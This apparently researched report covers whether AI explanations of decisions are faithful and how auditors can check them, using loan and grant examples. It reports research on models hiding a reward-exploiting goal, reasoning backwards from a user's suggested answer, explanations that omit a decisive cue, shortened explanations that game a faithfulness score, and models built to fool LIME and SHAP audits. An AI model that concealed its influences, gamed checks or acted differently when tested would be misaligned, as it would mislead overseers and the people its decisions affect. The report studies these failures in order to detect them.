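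The replacement might not work the same way as the original, so the researchers tested the map by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This fits the map well. But when they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 9, Claude answered 91, and by the same logic it should have answered 92. The map is probably right about the two sets of calculations and wrong or incomplete about some details.

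Tracing can also support a model's explanation. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question hadn't mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features representing it were active before Claude answered, mainly because of the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

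These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues tested the full replacement for a smaller model, leaving out the easiest predictions, and found that it predicted the same next word as the original only half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement's error in reproducing the original model's activity was about 22%.

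The method also doesn't explain attention, the process that determines which earlier words the model draws on. In another example, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The trace showed that Claude had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. But the trace couldn't show why Claude had relied on the user's suggestion, which is what someone worried about flattery would most want to know.

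Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended this kind of tracing, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers have identified as producing a behaviour, typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour. That isn't enough to clear the bank, because a postcode effect that changes 4% of decisions could lie entirely in the unexplained part.

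### The expert who was always wrong

When an explanation leaves out a hint that changed the answer, the model may have built the explanation from the answer alone, or the hint may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. The text can look the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, looked for a difference in the model's activations.

In the study, each model answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence before the question saying that an expert had reviewed it and concluded that a particular option was correct. That option was always wrong. The models had to explain their answers afterwards.

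| Model | Increase in choosing the expert's answer (percentage points) | Explanations that mentioned the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 | 1.37% |

The expert's opinion strongly influenced the decisions, but the explanations almost never credited it. The 6.43% figure overstates how often they did, because Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert only 3.1% of the time when it followed the expert, compared with 16.7% when it resisted. The explanations were cut off after 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

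Eftekharizadeh then tested three kinds of internal evidence that researchers commonly use to argue that a model uses a piece of information. Each kind can appear even when the model doesn't use the information, so each needs its own control.

### Important, transferable and readable

The first kind of evidence is that a few components are especially important to the explanation. A component can be important because it helps the model write fluent sentences about anything, so the control compares the top components with randomly chosen ones of the same type in the same layers. In an earlier trial with a different cue, this method worked well on the model's answers. The top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as the random ones. For the explanations, the ratio was only 1.85, below the minimum of 2 set for the test, and the effect was small compared with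 its variability. The result could mean that no small group of components carries the expert's opinion into the explanation, or that the test was too weak to find one.

The second is that activations are transferable, meaning that copying them from the run in which the model answers into the run in which it explains will shift the explanation. Eftekharizadeh measured how much copying shifted the model's probabilities for the explanation's first word, as a percentage of the shift caused by changing which option the expert names. The result was 19.4%, but copying from a run in which the expert had named a different option gave 18.9%, so the shift is weak evidence that the activations carried the expert's opinion. Much of it came from a misalignment that put activations for the expert's sentence into positions in the question. After a correction for this, the expert's choice of option made no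 detectable difference.

Third, the expert's opinion can be read from the activations. A direction fitted to some of the questions accounted for 94% to 97% of how the activations for other questions changed when the expert named a different option. But the expert's sentence was part of the input, so we would expect the activations to reflect it even if it didn't affect the answer, just as a grant application can name the applicant's university whether or not the panel cares about it. The opinion was about equally readable in the two Llama models, yet it changed the smaller model's answers less than half as often as the larger model's.

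To test whether the models used the readable information, Eftekharizadeh erased the direction at the point where the model gives its answer and checked whether the explanation changed. The effect was strongest in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction moved the explanation 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice did. This effect was tiny but statistically clear, and it was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction typical of the model's activations.

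For the stricter control, the auditor in the bank example would assign the postcode labels to files at random, fit a direction to the scrambled data and erase that direction instead. This direction would come from the same files and procedure but contain no information about each file's real postcode. If erasing it changed decisions nearly as much as erasing the original direction did, she couldn't attribute the original result to postcodes.

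In Llama-3.2-3B, scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Under the study's rule, fixed in advance, a control had to reproduce less than half, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. The scrambled edits were about the same size as the original ones, so their size doesn't explain the result. Scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared, so it isn't a perfect control, but it revealed a weakness that the random direction did not.

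Neither of the other two main models passed. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. A related test found an effect in Qwen3-8B, but it was only about 0.01% of the natural shift.

### One partial pass

Llama-3.2-1B, the model added later, met the standard in one test. This test set the model's position along the direction to what it would have been if the expert had named a different option, rather than erasing the direction. The explanation moved by 0.047% of the natural shift, and scrambled directions reproduced only 16% to 23% of that movement.

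There are two reasons for doubt. The real edit was roughly three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones, so it may have had a bigger effect because it changed more. Also, the answer the model had to explain stayed the same when the expert's choice changed, so the expert went from agreeing with the answer to disagreeing with it. The disagreement may have changed the explanation, rather than the specific option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but doesn't treat it as proof.

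An earlier result for the same model shows why it helps to fix the rules in advance. Erasing the direction had a statistically clear effect of 0.18% on a preliminary set of questions, but on the final set the effect was −0.06%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The study concludes that it is "not established" that the explanations used the expert's opinion. This is a weaker claim than saying they didn't use it. The main test edited one direction, in one layer, at one position in the text. The expert's sentence was still in the input, so the model could have drawn on it again while writing the explanation, and an edit at another position might not have prevented this. The edits also left the written explanation unchanged at least 96% of the time, so they provide little evidence about what a user would have read.

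### What internal evidence adds

The bank can answer its question about postcodes by changing the postcode and rerunning the model, which is easier and more convincing than looking inside it. Likewise, the firmest finding about causes in the study of the false expert came from asking each question with and without the expert's sentence.

Internal evidence is more useful when different processes give the same output, as with the two ways of adding 36 and 59. In principle, it could also settle cases that counterfactual tests on the inputs can't, like the late grant application. It works like a record of the intermediate steps, and nobody wrote that record with an investigation in mind.

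Looking inside the model may also help when a factor is hard to remove from the input. Suppose the bank's model infers an applicant's ethnicity from her name, school and postcode together. Changing any one of these might make little difference, because the model could still infer her ethnicity from the other two. If the auditor could find a direction for the inferred ethnicity and erase it, she could test whether the inference affects the decision. She would need the scrambled-label control, and she would have to check that she hadn't also erased something else, such as income.

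Internal evidence can also reveal a motive that a model has learned to conceal. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to satisfy the supposed biases of the software that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias was towards poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Features related to the biases were active in conversations on many different subjects, and suppressing them cut the chance of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and an auditor who didn't would have a much harder job.

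Barez and colleagues argue that evidence from inside a model is most needed for detecting hidden intentions and for verifying that the model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. That is a good reason to develop methods for looking inside models, but current methods can't rule out hidden intentions or capabilities if they leave a fifth or more of a behaviour unexplained.

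The review also finds that studies in this field often report carefully selected examples, omit failures and lack comparisons with simpler methods. According to the review, they focus more on whether people can understand an explanation than on whether it is accurate. A researcher's account of a model can therefore be plausible without being accurate, as can the model's account of itself.

### Cost and the largest models

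Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a trace took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, tracing just one loan application from each of the 80 pairs whose decisions flipped would take 240 hours. If about one in four traces succeeded, the auditor would learn something useful from about 20 of them. These estimates are probably optimistic, because real applications are much longer than the prompts in the paper. Someone also has to train the replacement features for each model before tracing can begin.

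Software has reduced some of this work by extracting millions of features, proposing circuits and describing what the features seem to represent. Still, Barez and colleagues, who reviewed methods up to mid-2026, describe analysing large models and complex behaviour as slow and expensive. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token. A model that reasons before deciding on a loan may produce thousands of tokens, each of which can affect later ones, and researchers don't yet have a good way to combine the explanations of individual tokens into one account of the decision.

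The experiments described here used small models. The models in the study of the false expert had between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight model in 2024. Developers can also record and edit activations in their largest models, so the methods could in principle be used on those too. But a scrambled-label test that works on a model with 8 billion parameters doesn't show that a far larger model's explanation is accurate, and a direction found in one model can't simply be reused in another.

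Looking inside a model also requires access to its activations. A bank that uses a developer's model over the internet usually receives only text. It can change an applicant's postcode and rerun the file, but it would need the developer's help to look at the activations.

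## Can a model learn to report its own decision process accurately?

A bank that can't see its model's activations can still ask the model how it makes decisions. Developers could train a model to report its decision process more accurately, but they would need to know which reports are correct. One way to know is to give the model a preference that researchers chose, then check whether it reports that preference when asked.

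### Installing a known preference

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. Each agent preferred the option with the higher weighted total.

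Suppose Macbeth's weights are 100 for ceiling height, −50 for floor area and zero for everything else, with each attribute on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Ceiling height | Floor area | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condo A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 80 − 45 = 35 |
| Condo B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 − 5 = 45 |

Macbeth chooses B, partly because it is small. Common sense wouldn't predict that, which is why the researchers used random weights.

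The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in total, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the installed ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned the preferences fairly well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't infer the answer from them.

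| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from the original models (control) | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Models' own preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Models' own preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

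The control compares the trained models' weights with reports from the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices. Those reports barely matched the weights, so the trained models' own reports weren't just guesses about what people usually want in a condo.

For the third row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. For the last two rows, they asked the models about 100 new agents, for whom the models had to rely on their existing preferences. Training on reports of installed preferences also improved the models' reports of these existing preferences. This result matters most for practical use, because most of the preferences a bank wants to know about will not have been installed.

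For GPT-4o, the squared correlation, which is the share of variation in one set of weights that the other accounts for, rose from about 29% to 55%. The later correlations are close to the 0.80 that people reached in one study of choices between homes. As in that study, the question listed every attribute, which limits the test.

A model can also learn to choose well long before it can report its preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ran a similar experiment on open Qwen3 models and tested them at several points during training. At an early point, the fitted weights of the largest, 32-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.82 with the installed ones, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its fitted weights. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though the researchers had trained the model only on choices.

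Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but the same training didn't teach them to report their decision process accurately. In two of them, the reported weights correlated negatively with the fitted ones, a result the researchers can't explain. So a bank can't infer from a model's good decisions that its explanations are accurate.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

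A model might report its decision process accurately because it is good at predicting language models in general, not because it has access to its own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training two models to explain Qwen3-8B. In one task, the two models predicted whether removing a hint from an exam question would change Qwen's answer, and to what. In another, they predicted the effect of overwriting some of Qwen's activations.

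| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Correct about removing a hint | Correct about overwriting activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the answer changed in about half the cases. Training helped both explainers, but it helped Qwen more. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings.

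A third task suggests that an explainer's similarity to the model it explains matters more than being the same model. The explainers had to describe what features inside Llama-3.1-8B responded to. Llama-3-8B, its predecessor, scored 77.0 out of 100, about the same as the 76.2 that Llama-3.1-8B scored on itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 after the researchers trained a component to translate between the two models' activations. If this holds more widely, a bank might get equally good explanations of its model from a closely related one.

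Other comparisons of models explaining themselves and each other had different results. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations helped observers slightly more than other models' explanations did. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models without special training to predict things such as the fifth word of their own reply or what they would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. On average, the models predicted their own responses better than other models predicted them. Chance alone would produce a margin that large about 2% of the time.

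But *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, so greater capability can sometimes make up for lacking whatever access a model has to itself. One other pair of models did show the advantage on one task.

### Two experiments that had other explanations

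*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment that other researchers took as evidence that models can observe their own activations.

In the first kind of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce in a model. They show the model some sentences labelled by group and ask it to label new ones. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the model probably sorted the sentences by their content, even though the task seems to require it to read its own activations. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer has processed them, and it did at least as well as the model. When they chose groups that had no connection to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always giving the more common label.

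In a related experiment, models chose from three answers to predict how strongly they would hold to a fact when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. On one version of the question, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57%.

The second kind of experiment comes from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did, and they rarely reported one when there was none. Singh and colleagues added a condition that left the activations unchanged and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Lindsey's result had replicated in two open models,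 Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, but both often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when given the option to answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart.

These models may have noticed that something was unusual without knowing what it was. The Claude models might do better, but Singh and colleagues had no access to the one Lindsey tested.

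Neither criticism undermines the experiments with installed preferences, because random weights can't be guessed from the question. Li and colleagues' comparison also holds to some extent, since Llama was given the same questions as Qwen and did worse. Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett and colleagues had strong controls, but still think the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves.

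*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than anything an outsider could learn with the same amount of computation or less. This is a sensible standard for the bank. If rerunning an application with a different income takes no more computation than asking the model about income, and gives a more reliable answer, the bank has little reason to ask.

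### Stored facts and present decisions

A model can describe itself accurately without observing anything. In Lindsey's example, a model correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. Similarly, training on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught GPT-4o to choose high ceilings for him and to say that he likes them. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this causal bypassing. The training makes the report match the model's internal state, but the report doesn't depend on that state. Plunkett and colleagues say their own results could have arisen this way.

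If a model decides every case in the same way, a stored description of its policy is as accurate as an observation of each decision. The two can differ when a decision departs from the policy. If the bank's model has stored the fact that it relies mainly on income and debt, it will give that explanation to every applicant, including the few whose postcode changes the decision. An observation of each decision could identify those few.

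A stored description can also go out of date. If retraining makes the model give debt more weight, the model may still describe its old policy.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this doesn't always happen. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without some part of the prompt, such as a hint. The correct explanations came from the model's behaviour before this training. The training itself changed the model's behaviour somewhat, although the researchers penalised such changes. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations mostly matched the new behaviour:

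| Task | Explanations that matched the new behaviour, where old and new differed |
| --- | --- |
| Exam questions with hints | 79% |
| Judging who is in the wrong in a dispute | 82% |
| Refusing or answering a request | 63% |

The model could also explain behaviour it learned later, so it wasn't simply repeating memorised explanations. After the researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations, it correctly predicted how those answers would change 90.5% of the time.

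This worked only under certain conditions. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. When the researchers randomly corrupted some of the training explanations, the model still learned to explain its current behaviour if at least 70% were right, but not if 60% or fewer were. Explanations based on Llama's behaviour did less harm, even though they agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. The model still explained itself better than it explained Llama or the original Qwen, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

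Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts. Copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is evidence that answers and explanations drew on some of the same activations. But the researchers trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, so the result might not carry over to a loan decision with dozens of factors.

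### Rewarding faithful explanations

Developers could also reward a model directly for naming the factors that changed its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

In the researchers' example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and it has to say why. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers change the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Because the added word changed the answer, the model is rewarded if its explanation mentions the word. If the answer had stayed the same, the model would be rewarded for leaving the word out. The researchers used the same procedure with opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A.

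They scored the explanations by the correlation between whether an addition changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Additions changed the answer in half of the test cases. A model that always mentioned the addition would score zero, as would one that never did. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of each kind, and the model mentions the addition in 800 of the cases where it mattered and 200 where it didn't. The correlation is then:

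(800 × 800 − 200 × 200) / (1,000 × 1,000) = 0.60

So a score of 0.60 means that the explanation is right about the addition 80% of the time.

Before training, the models scored near zero. After training, Llama scored 0.536 on added words and Qwen scored 0.404. If they mentioned the additions about half the time, these scores mean they were right in roughly 77% and 70% of cases. On added opinions, Llama scored 0.664 and Qwen scored 0.607.

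The researchers also tried simpler training, in which the models only had to say yes or no when asked whether the addition had changed their answer. This worked about as well for added words, with scores of 0.537 and 0.552. But when these models had to explain their answers, they often gave generic explanations instead of crediting the addition. A model can apparently learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it, so it may be worth asking about a suspected factor directly. The comparison is harder for opinions because the paper gives exactly the same two scores for both kinds of training, which may be a copying error.

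A score of 0.60 would also be less useful to the bank than it sounds. Suppose its model mentions the postcode in 80% of the cases where it changed the decision and 20% of the cases where it didn't. In 1,000 applications, the postcode changes about 40 decisions, so the model would correctly mention the postcode in 32 cases and wrongly mention it in 192 of the other 960. Only about one in seven of its mentions would be right.

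The researchers' measure of success also leaves some doubt. Before training, they determined which additions mattered, and they didn't update this as the model changed. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the model's decisions may have shifted to fit the old labels, which could account for part of the gain. They also detected mentions by searching for the added word, so an explanation that called the teacher's opinion irrelevant could count as mentioning it.

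### Right reports that bypass the signal

Researchers can test whether a report depends on what it describes by changing the thing described and seeing whether the report changes too. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, mostly did this with quantities much simpler than a preference. In one set of experiments, they trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron, one of the units that make up a layer, as the model read a particular word.

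After ordinary training, the reports were highly accurate. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activation with a random value and asked again. If the model was reading the neuron, its report should have followed the new value. For neurons in early layers, and words close to the question, it often did, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, the reports were usually no better than chance unless the word was the last one before the question. The models had apparently learned to estimate the activation from the surrounding text, which works only when the activation hasn't been altered.

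To address this, Tang and colleagues overwrote the activation during training as well. They rewarded the model for reporting the neuron's natural activation in some cases and the random value in others, and penalized it for changes in how it handled ordinary text. The reports then matched overwritten values much better, especially for neurons in the middle layers, and were at least as accurate about natural ones. The advantage over ordinary training was greatest on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. How a model arrives at a correct report therefore matters in practice, because a report based on a clue that usually accompanies the real cause may fail when the clue no longer matches the cause.

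The models learned to report only the neurons and layers they were trained on. With a fixed amount of training data, a model could learn to report roughly ten neurons. A neuron's activation is also much simpler than a reason for rejecting a loan. In principle, the bank's developer could find the direction for an applicant's inferred ethnicity, overwrite it during training and reward the model for reporting the change. But nobody in these experiments trained a model to report anything that complex.

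The overwriting test can also be too strict. Tang and colleagues point out that other parts of a model sometimes compensate for the change, so a report might stay the same even though it normally depends on the neuron.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a sign of causal bypassing in installed preferences. They made 32 pairs of models by adding a small set of trainable parameters to two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one from early in its training and one from late. Both models in a pair learned the same new agent's preferences from the same choices, but only the one built on the later version could report them accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each added part contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns of contributions are identical, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

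The method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it could be useful when nobody can check the report's content. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't settle whether a particular model's reports are accurate. Every accurate reporter was also built on the later version, so some of the difference in scores may come from that version's extra training rather than from accurate reporting. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the accurate reporters with low scores may be "correct confabulators", which give the right answer through a process unconnected to their choices.

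### Learning to pass the test

Training a model on a test of its explanations can improve its score without making its other explanations more accurate. Cheah and colleagues checked for two such shortcuts. Their trained models didn't copy more of the question to make sure they mentioned the added word, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they left the word out. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention the word wrongly, but may also leave out useful context.

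A model could also learn to recognise the kinds of influence its trainers use. The best check is to test it on a kind it never saw in training. Cheah and colleagues' models did well on new sets of questions, with scores of up to 0.691, but poorly on new kinds of added text. After training on added words, Llama scored only 0.178 on added opinions. Training on added opinions didn't help Llama with added words, and Qwen's training didn't carry over in either direction. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, training on installed preferences did carry over to the models' own preferences, but the task was still to weigh five listed attributes.

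Suppose the developer of the bank's model trains it to disclose hints and reports a score of 0.66. The auditor found earlier that the model cited the postcode in only 10% of the pairs where the decision flipped. If she repeats her test and the figure is still about 10%, the training has probably taught the model little beyond disclosing hints. If the figure has risen to about half, which she would expect from faithful explanations because some flips are random, the training has improved the model's explanations more generally. She should also check the pairs that didn't flip, in case the model now mentions postcodes in every explanation.

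Her test is no longer unseen once the developer trains on postcodes or uses her results to choose between versions of the model. She would then need to test a different feature, such as the applicant's school or the order of the documents in the file.

Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train a model's visible reasoning directly, because doing so could teach the model to deceive. They hope that training on separate reports would make the reasoning more faithful without this risk, but they haven't tested that. Li and colleagues warn that a model that understands itself better might also be better at behaving differently when it is being evaluated. The auditor's files should therefore look like the bank's ordinary applications, so that the model has no obvious sign that it is being tested.

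## What can an outsider verify when the decision-maker controls the evidence?

A rejected applicant usually has one decision and one letter. Unless she can legally demand documents, the decision-maker chooses what else she sees.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an outsider who is given an explanation for a decision to a person turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer refuses people because of their skin colour, but gives each of them a more acceptable reason, such as their white shoes. The person turned away knows that he is wearing white shoes and was refused entry, which fits the explanation, but he can't see whether the bouncer admits other people in white shoes.

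### A rule to fit any letter

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can't expose a dishonest decision-maker. After rejecting an applicant on forbidden grounds, the decision-maker can cite a rule that uses only permitted facts and gives the same result. Such a rule always exists, since a rule could reject exactly this applicant and accept everyone else. Half of all possible rules based on permitted facts fit any single decision, because every rule that would reject an applicant has an opposite that would accept them.

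Suppose the foundation may consider only whether the budget is within the limit, whether the methods are sound and whether the track record is strong. That makes eight kinds of application. A rule assigns "fund" or "reject" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. One rejection rules out 128 of them, and a decision on a second kind of application leaves 64. Even after one decision on each of the eight kinds, one rule still fits. The decisions fit no rule only if two applications of the same kind get different outcomes.

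Software can automatically invent a false rule to explain a decision. In one of Le Merrer and Trédan's examples, a bouncer refuses guests in disguise if they are 60 or over. The researchers' program deletes the question about age from the rule and keeps the branch that applied to the refused guest. A 62-year-old would then be told that the disguise was the reason, even though a 49-year-old in the same disguise would get in.

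### When two applicants compare letters

Suppose the foundation is legally allowed to consider only budgets and methods scores, but it secretly rejects applications from new universities. Two applicants, Priya and Tom, show each other their letters.

| | Priya | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University | New | Old |
| Budget | £480,000 | £480,000 |
| Methods score | 7 | 7 |
| Decision | Rejected | Funded |
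| Reason in the letter | The budget was over £400,000 | The methods score was at least 7 |

Each letter is believable by itself, but no rule based on budgets and methods scores could have funded Tom and rejected Priya, because their applications have the same budget and the same methods score. A rule that rejects every budget over £400,000 would have rejected Tom too, and a rule that funds every methods score of at least 7 would also have funded Priya.

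If Tom's methods score had been 8, the foundation could have claimed that it waives the budget limit for scores of 8 or more. The more facts a decider may consider, the harder it is to find two people who match on all of them. The letters show that something other than budgets and methods scores made a difference, but not that it was the university. Le Merrer and Trédan also assume that the decider applies one fixed rule, but a real panel or a language model might treat two identical applications differently by chance.

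To see how often such contradictions occur, they trained 30 small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They treated four details as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined entry for sex and marital status. Replacing all four details in one customer's record with another customer's changed the network's decision 4.25% of the time. Replacing only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time.

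Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that someone would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% sure of finding a contradiction. The usual formula for independent tests gives lower figures, about 106 and 1,700, but one applicant couldn't test even that many. A company can also block anyone who sends it hundreds of test cases. A journalist could collect letters from readers instead, but would have to find nearly identical cases among them.

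### Explanations that cover too few cases

An auditor with thousands of decisions and explanations may still be unable to check whether the explanations are accurate. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study explanations that give a simple rule for cases similar to the one explained. The auditor checks each rule against other cases it covers, but the data may contain hardly any such cases.

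They prove that the number of decisions she needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of cases that the narrowest explanation covers. If that share falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, she needs about 100 times as many decisions. Pooling a case or two from each of many explanations doesn't avoid this requirement, because whatever method she uses, there are some decisions and explanations for which too small a sample will give her the wrong answer at least a third of the time.

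Suppose each of the bank's letters gives a rule that covers people close to the recipient in income, debts, age and time at their address, and that 1 applicant in 10,000 is that close. Each rule would cover about five of the bank's 50,000 decisions a year, so the auditor would need four years of decisions to see 20 that it covers. A letter saying that the bank rejects everyone who earns under £32,000 might cover a fifth of applicants, so the auditor would need only about 100 decisions to see 20.

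The range of cases an explanation covers can become extremely narrow when a model uses many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If an explanation for a case on the outer sphere draws a straight boundary, it must either be wrong about at least a sixth of the cases in its range or cover at most 3^(1 − d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this is about 1 case in 1.2 billion. Real loan data may be much easier, and the researchers accept that auditors can check some rule-based explanations of simple tables.

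An explanation can pass this audit and still be wrong about the cause of the decision, as it can with a simulatability test. These limits apply to an auditor who can't choose the cases she sees. If she can submit her own, she can design them to test a single explanation, as in a counterfactual test, but the decider may then be able to tell that she is testing it.

### Models that behave differently when tested

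In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to hide a racist rule. Like LIME, the explanation tool SHAP alters a case's details and measures how the model's output changes. SHAP replaces some details with typical values, then divides the credit for the output among the features. Many of the altered records that both tools produce look unlike real ones. For instance, a record might give a 20-year-old a criminal history that would take 30 years to build up.

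The researchers took the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and added a made-up feature that had nothing to do with race. They also trained a program to recognise altered records. When the program judged a record to be real, the model they built rated every Black defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk. When the program judged a record to be altered, the model used the made-up feature instead.

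LIME then ranked the made-up feature as the most important one in every test case. SHAP was harder to fool, but it no longer ranked race first in 84% of cases. The version built to fool LIME still made exactly the same decisions about real defendants as the openly racist rule, and the version built to fool SHAP made the same decisions 91% of the time.

A disguise designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, so using both tools makes cheating harder. *SHLIME* (2025) reports that some combinations of the two detect the hidden bias much better. In one test of a disguised model in *Rule of Thumb* (2026), SHAP ranked race first in 4% of its explanations and the decoy first in 87%, while a newer tool ranked race first in 90.5%. These results are encouraging, but a decision-maker who knows which tool an auditor will use can try to design a disguise for it.

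A provider can also cheat without any special model, by changing some of its answers during the audit. Suppose an auditor submits 500 applications from each of two groups, and the bank's model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. If the auditor allows a gap of 5 percentage points, the bank can pass by changing 25 rejections in the second group to approvals. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a procedure that stops the provider from tailoring its changes to the auditor's cases.

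Publishing the decisions isn't enough to prevent this kind of deception. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a provider can still present a fair-looking substitute for an unfair model if auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations without inspecting the model itself.

### Sealing the rule before the decisions

Inventing a new rule for each letter works only if nobody can hold the decider to an earlier one. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose that organisations make a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to putting a document in a sealed envelope. The foundation could do it like this:

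1. Before it sees any applications, it writes its rule in a computer file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a standard procedure that produces a short "fingerprint", and publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
3. If someone challenges a decision, it gives the file to a court, which computes the fingerprint again and compares the two.

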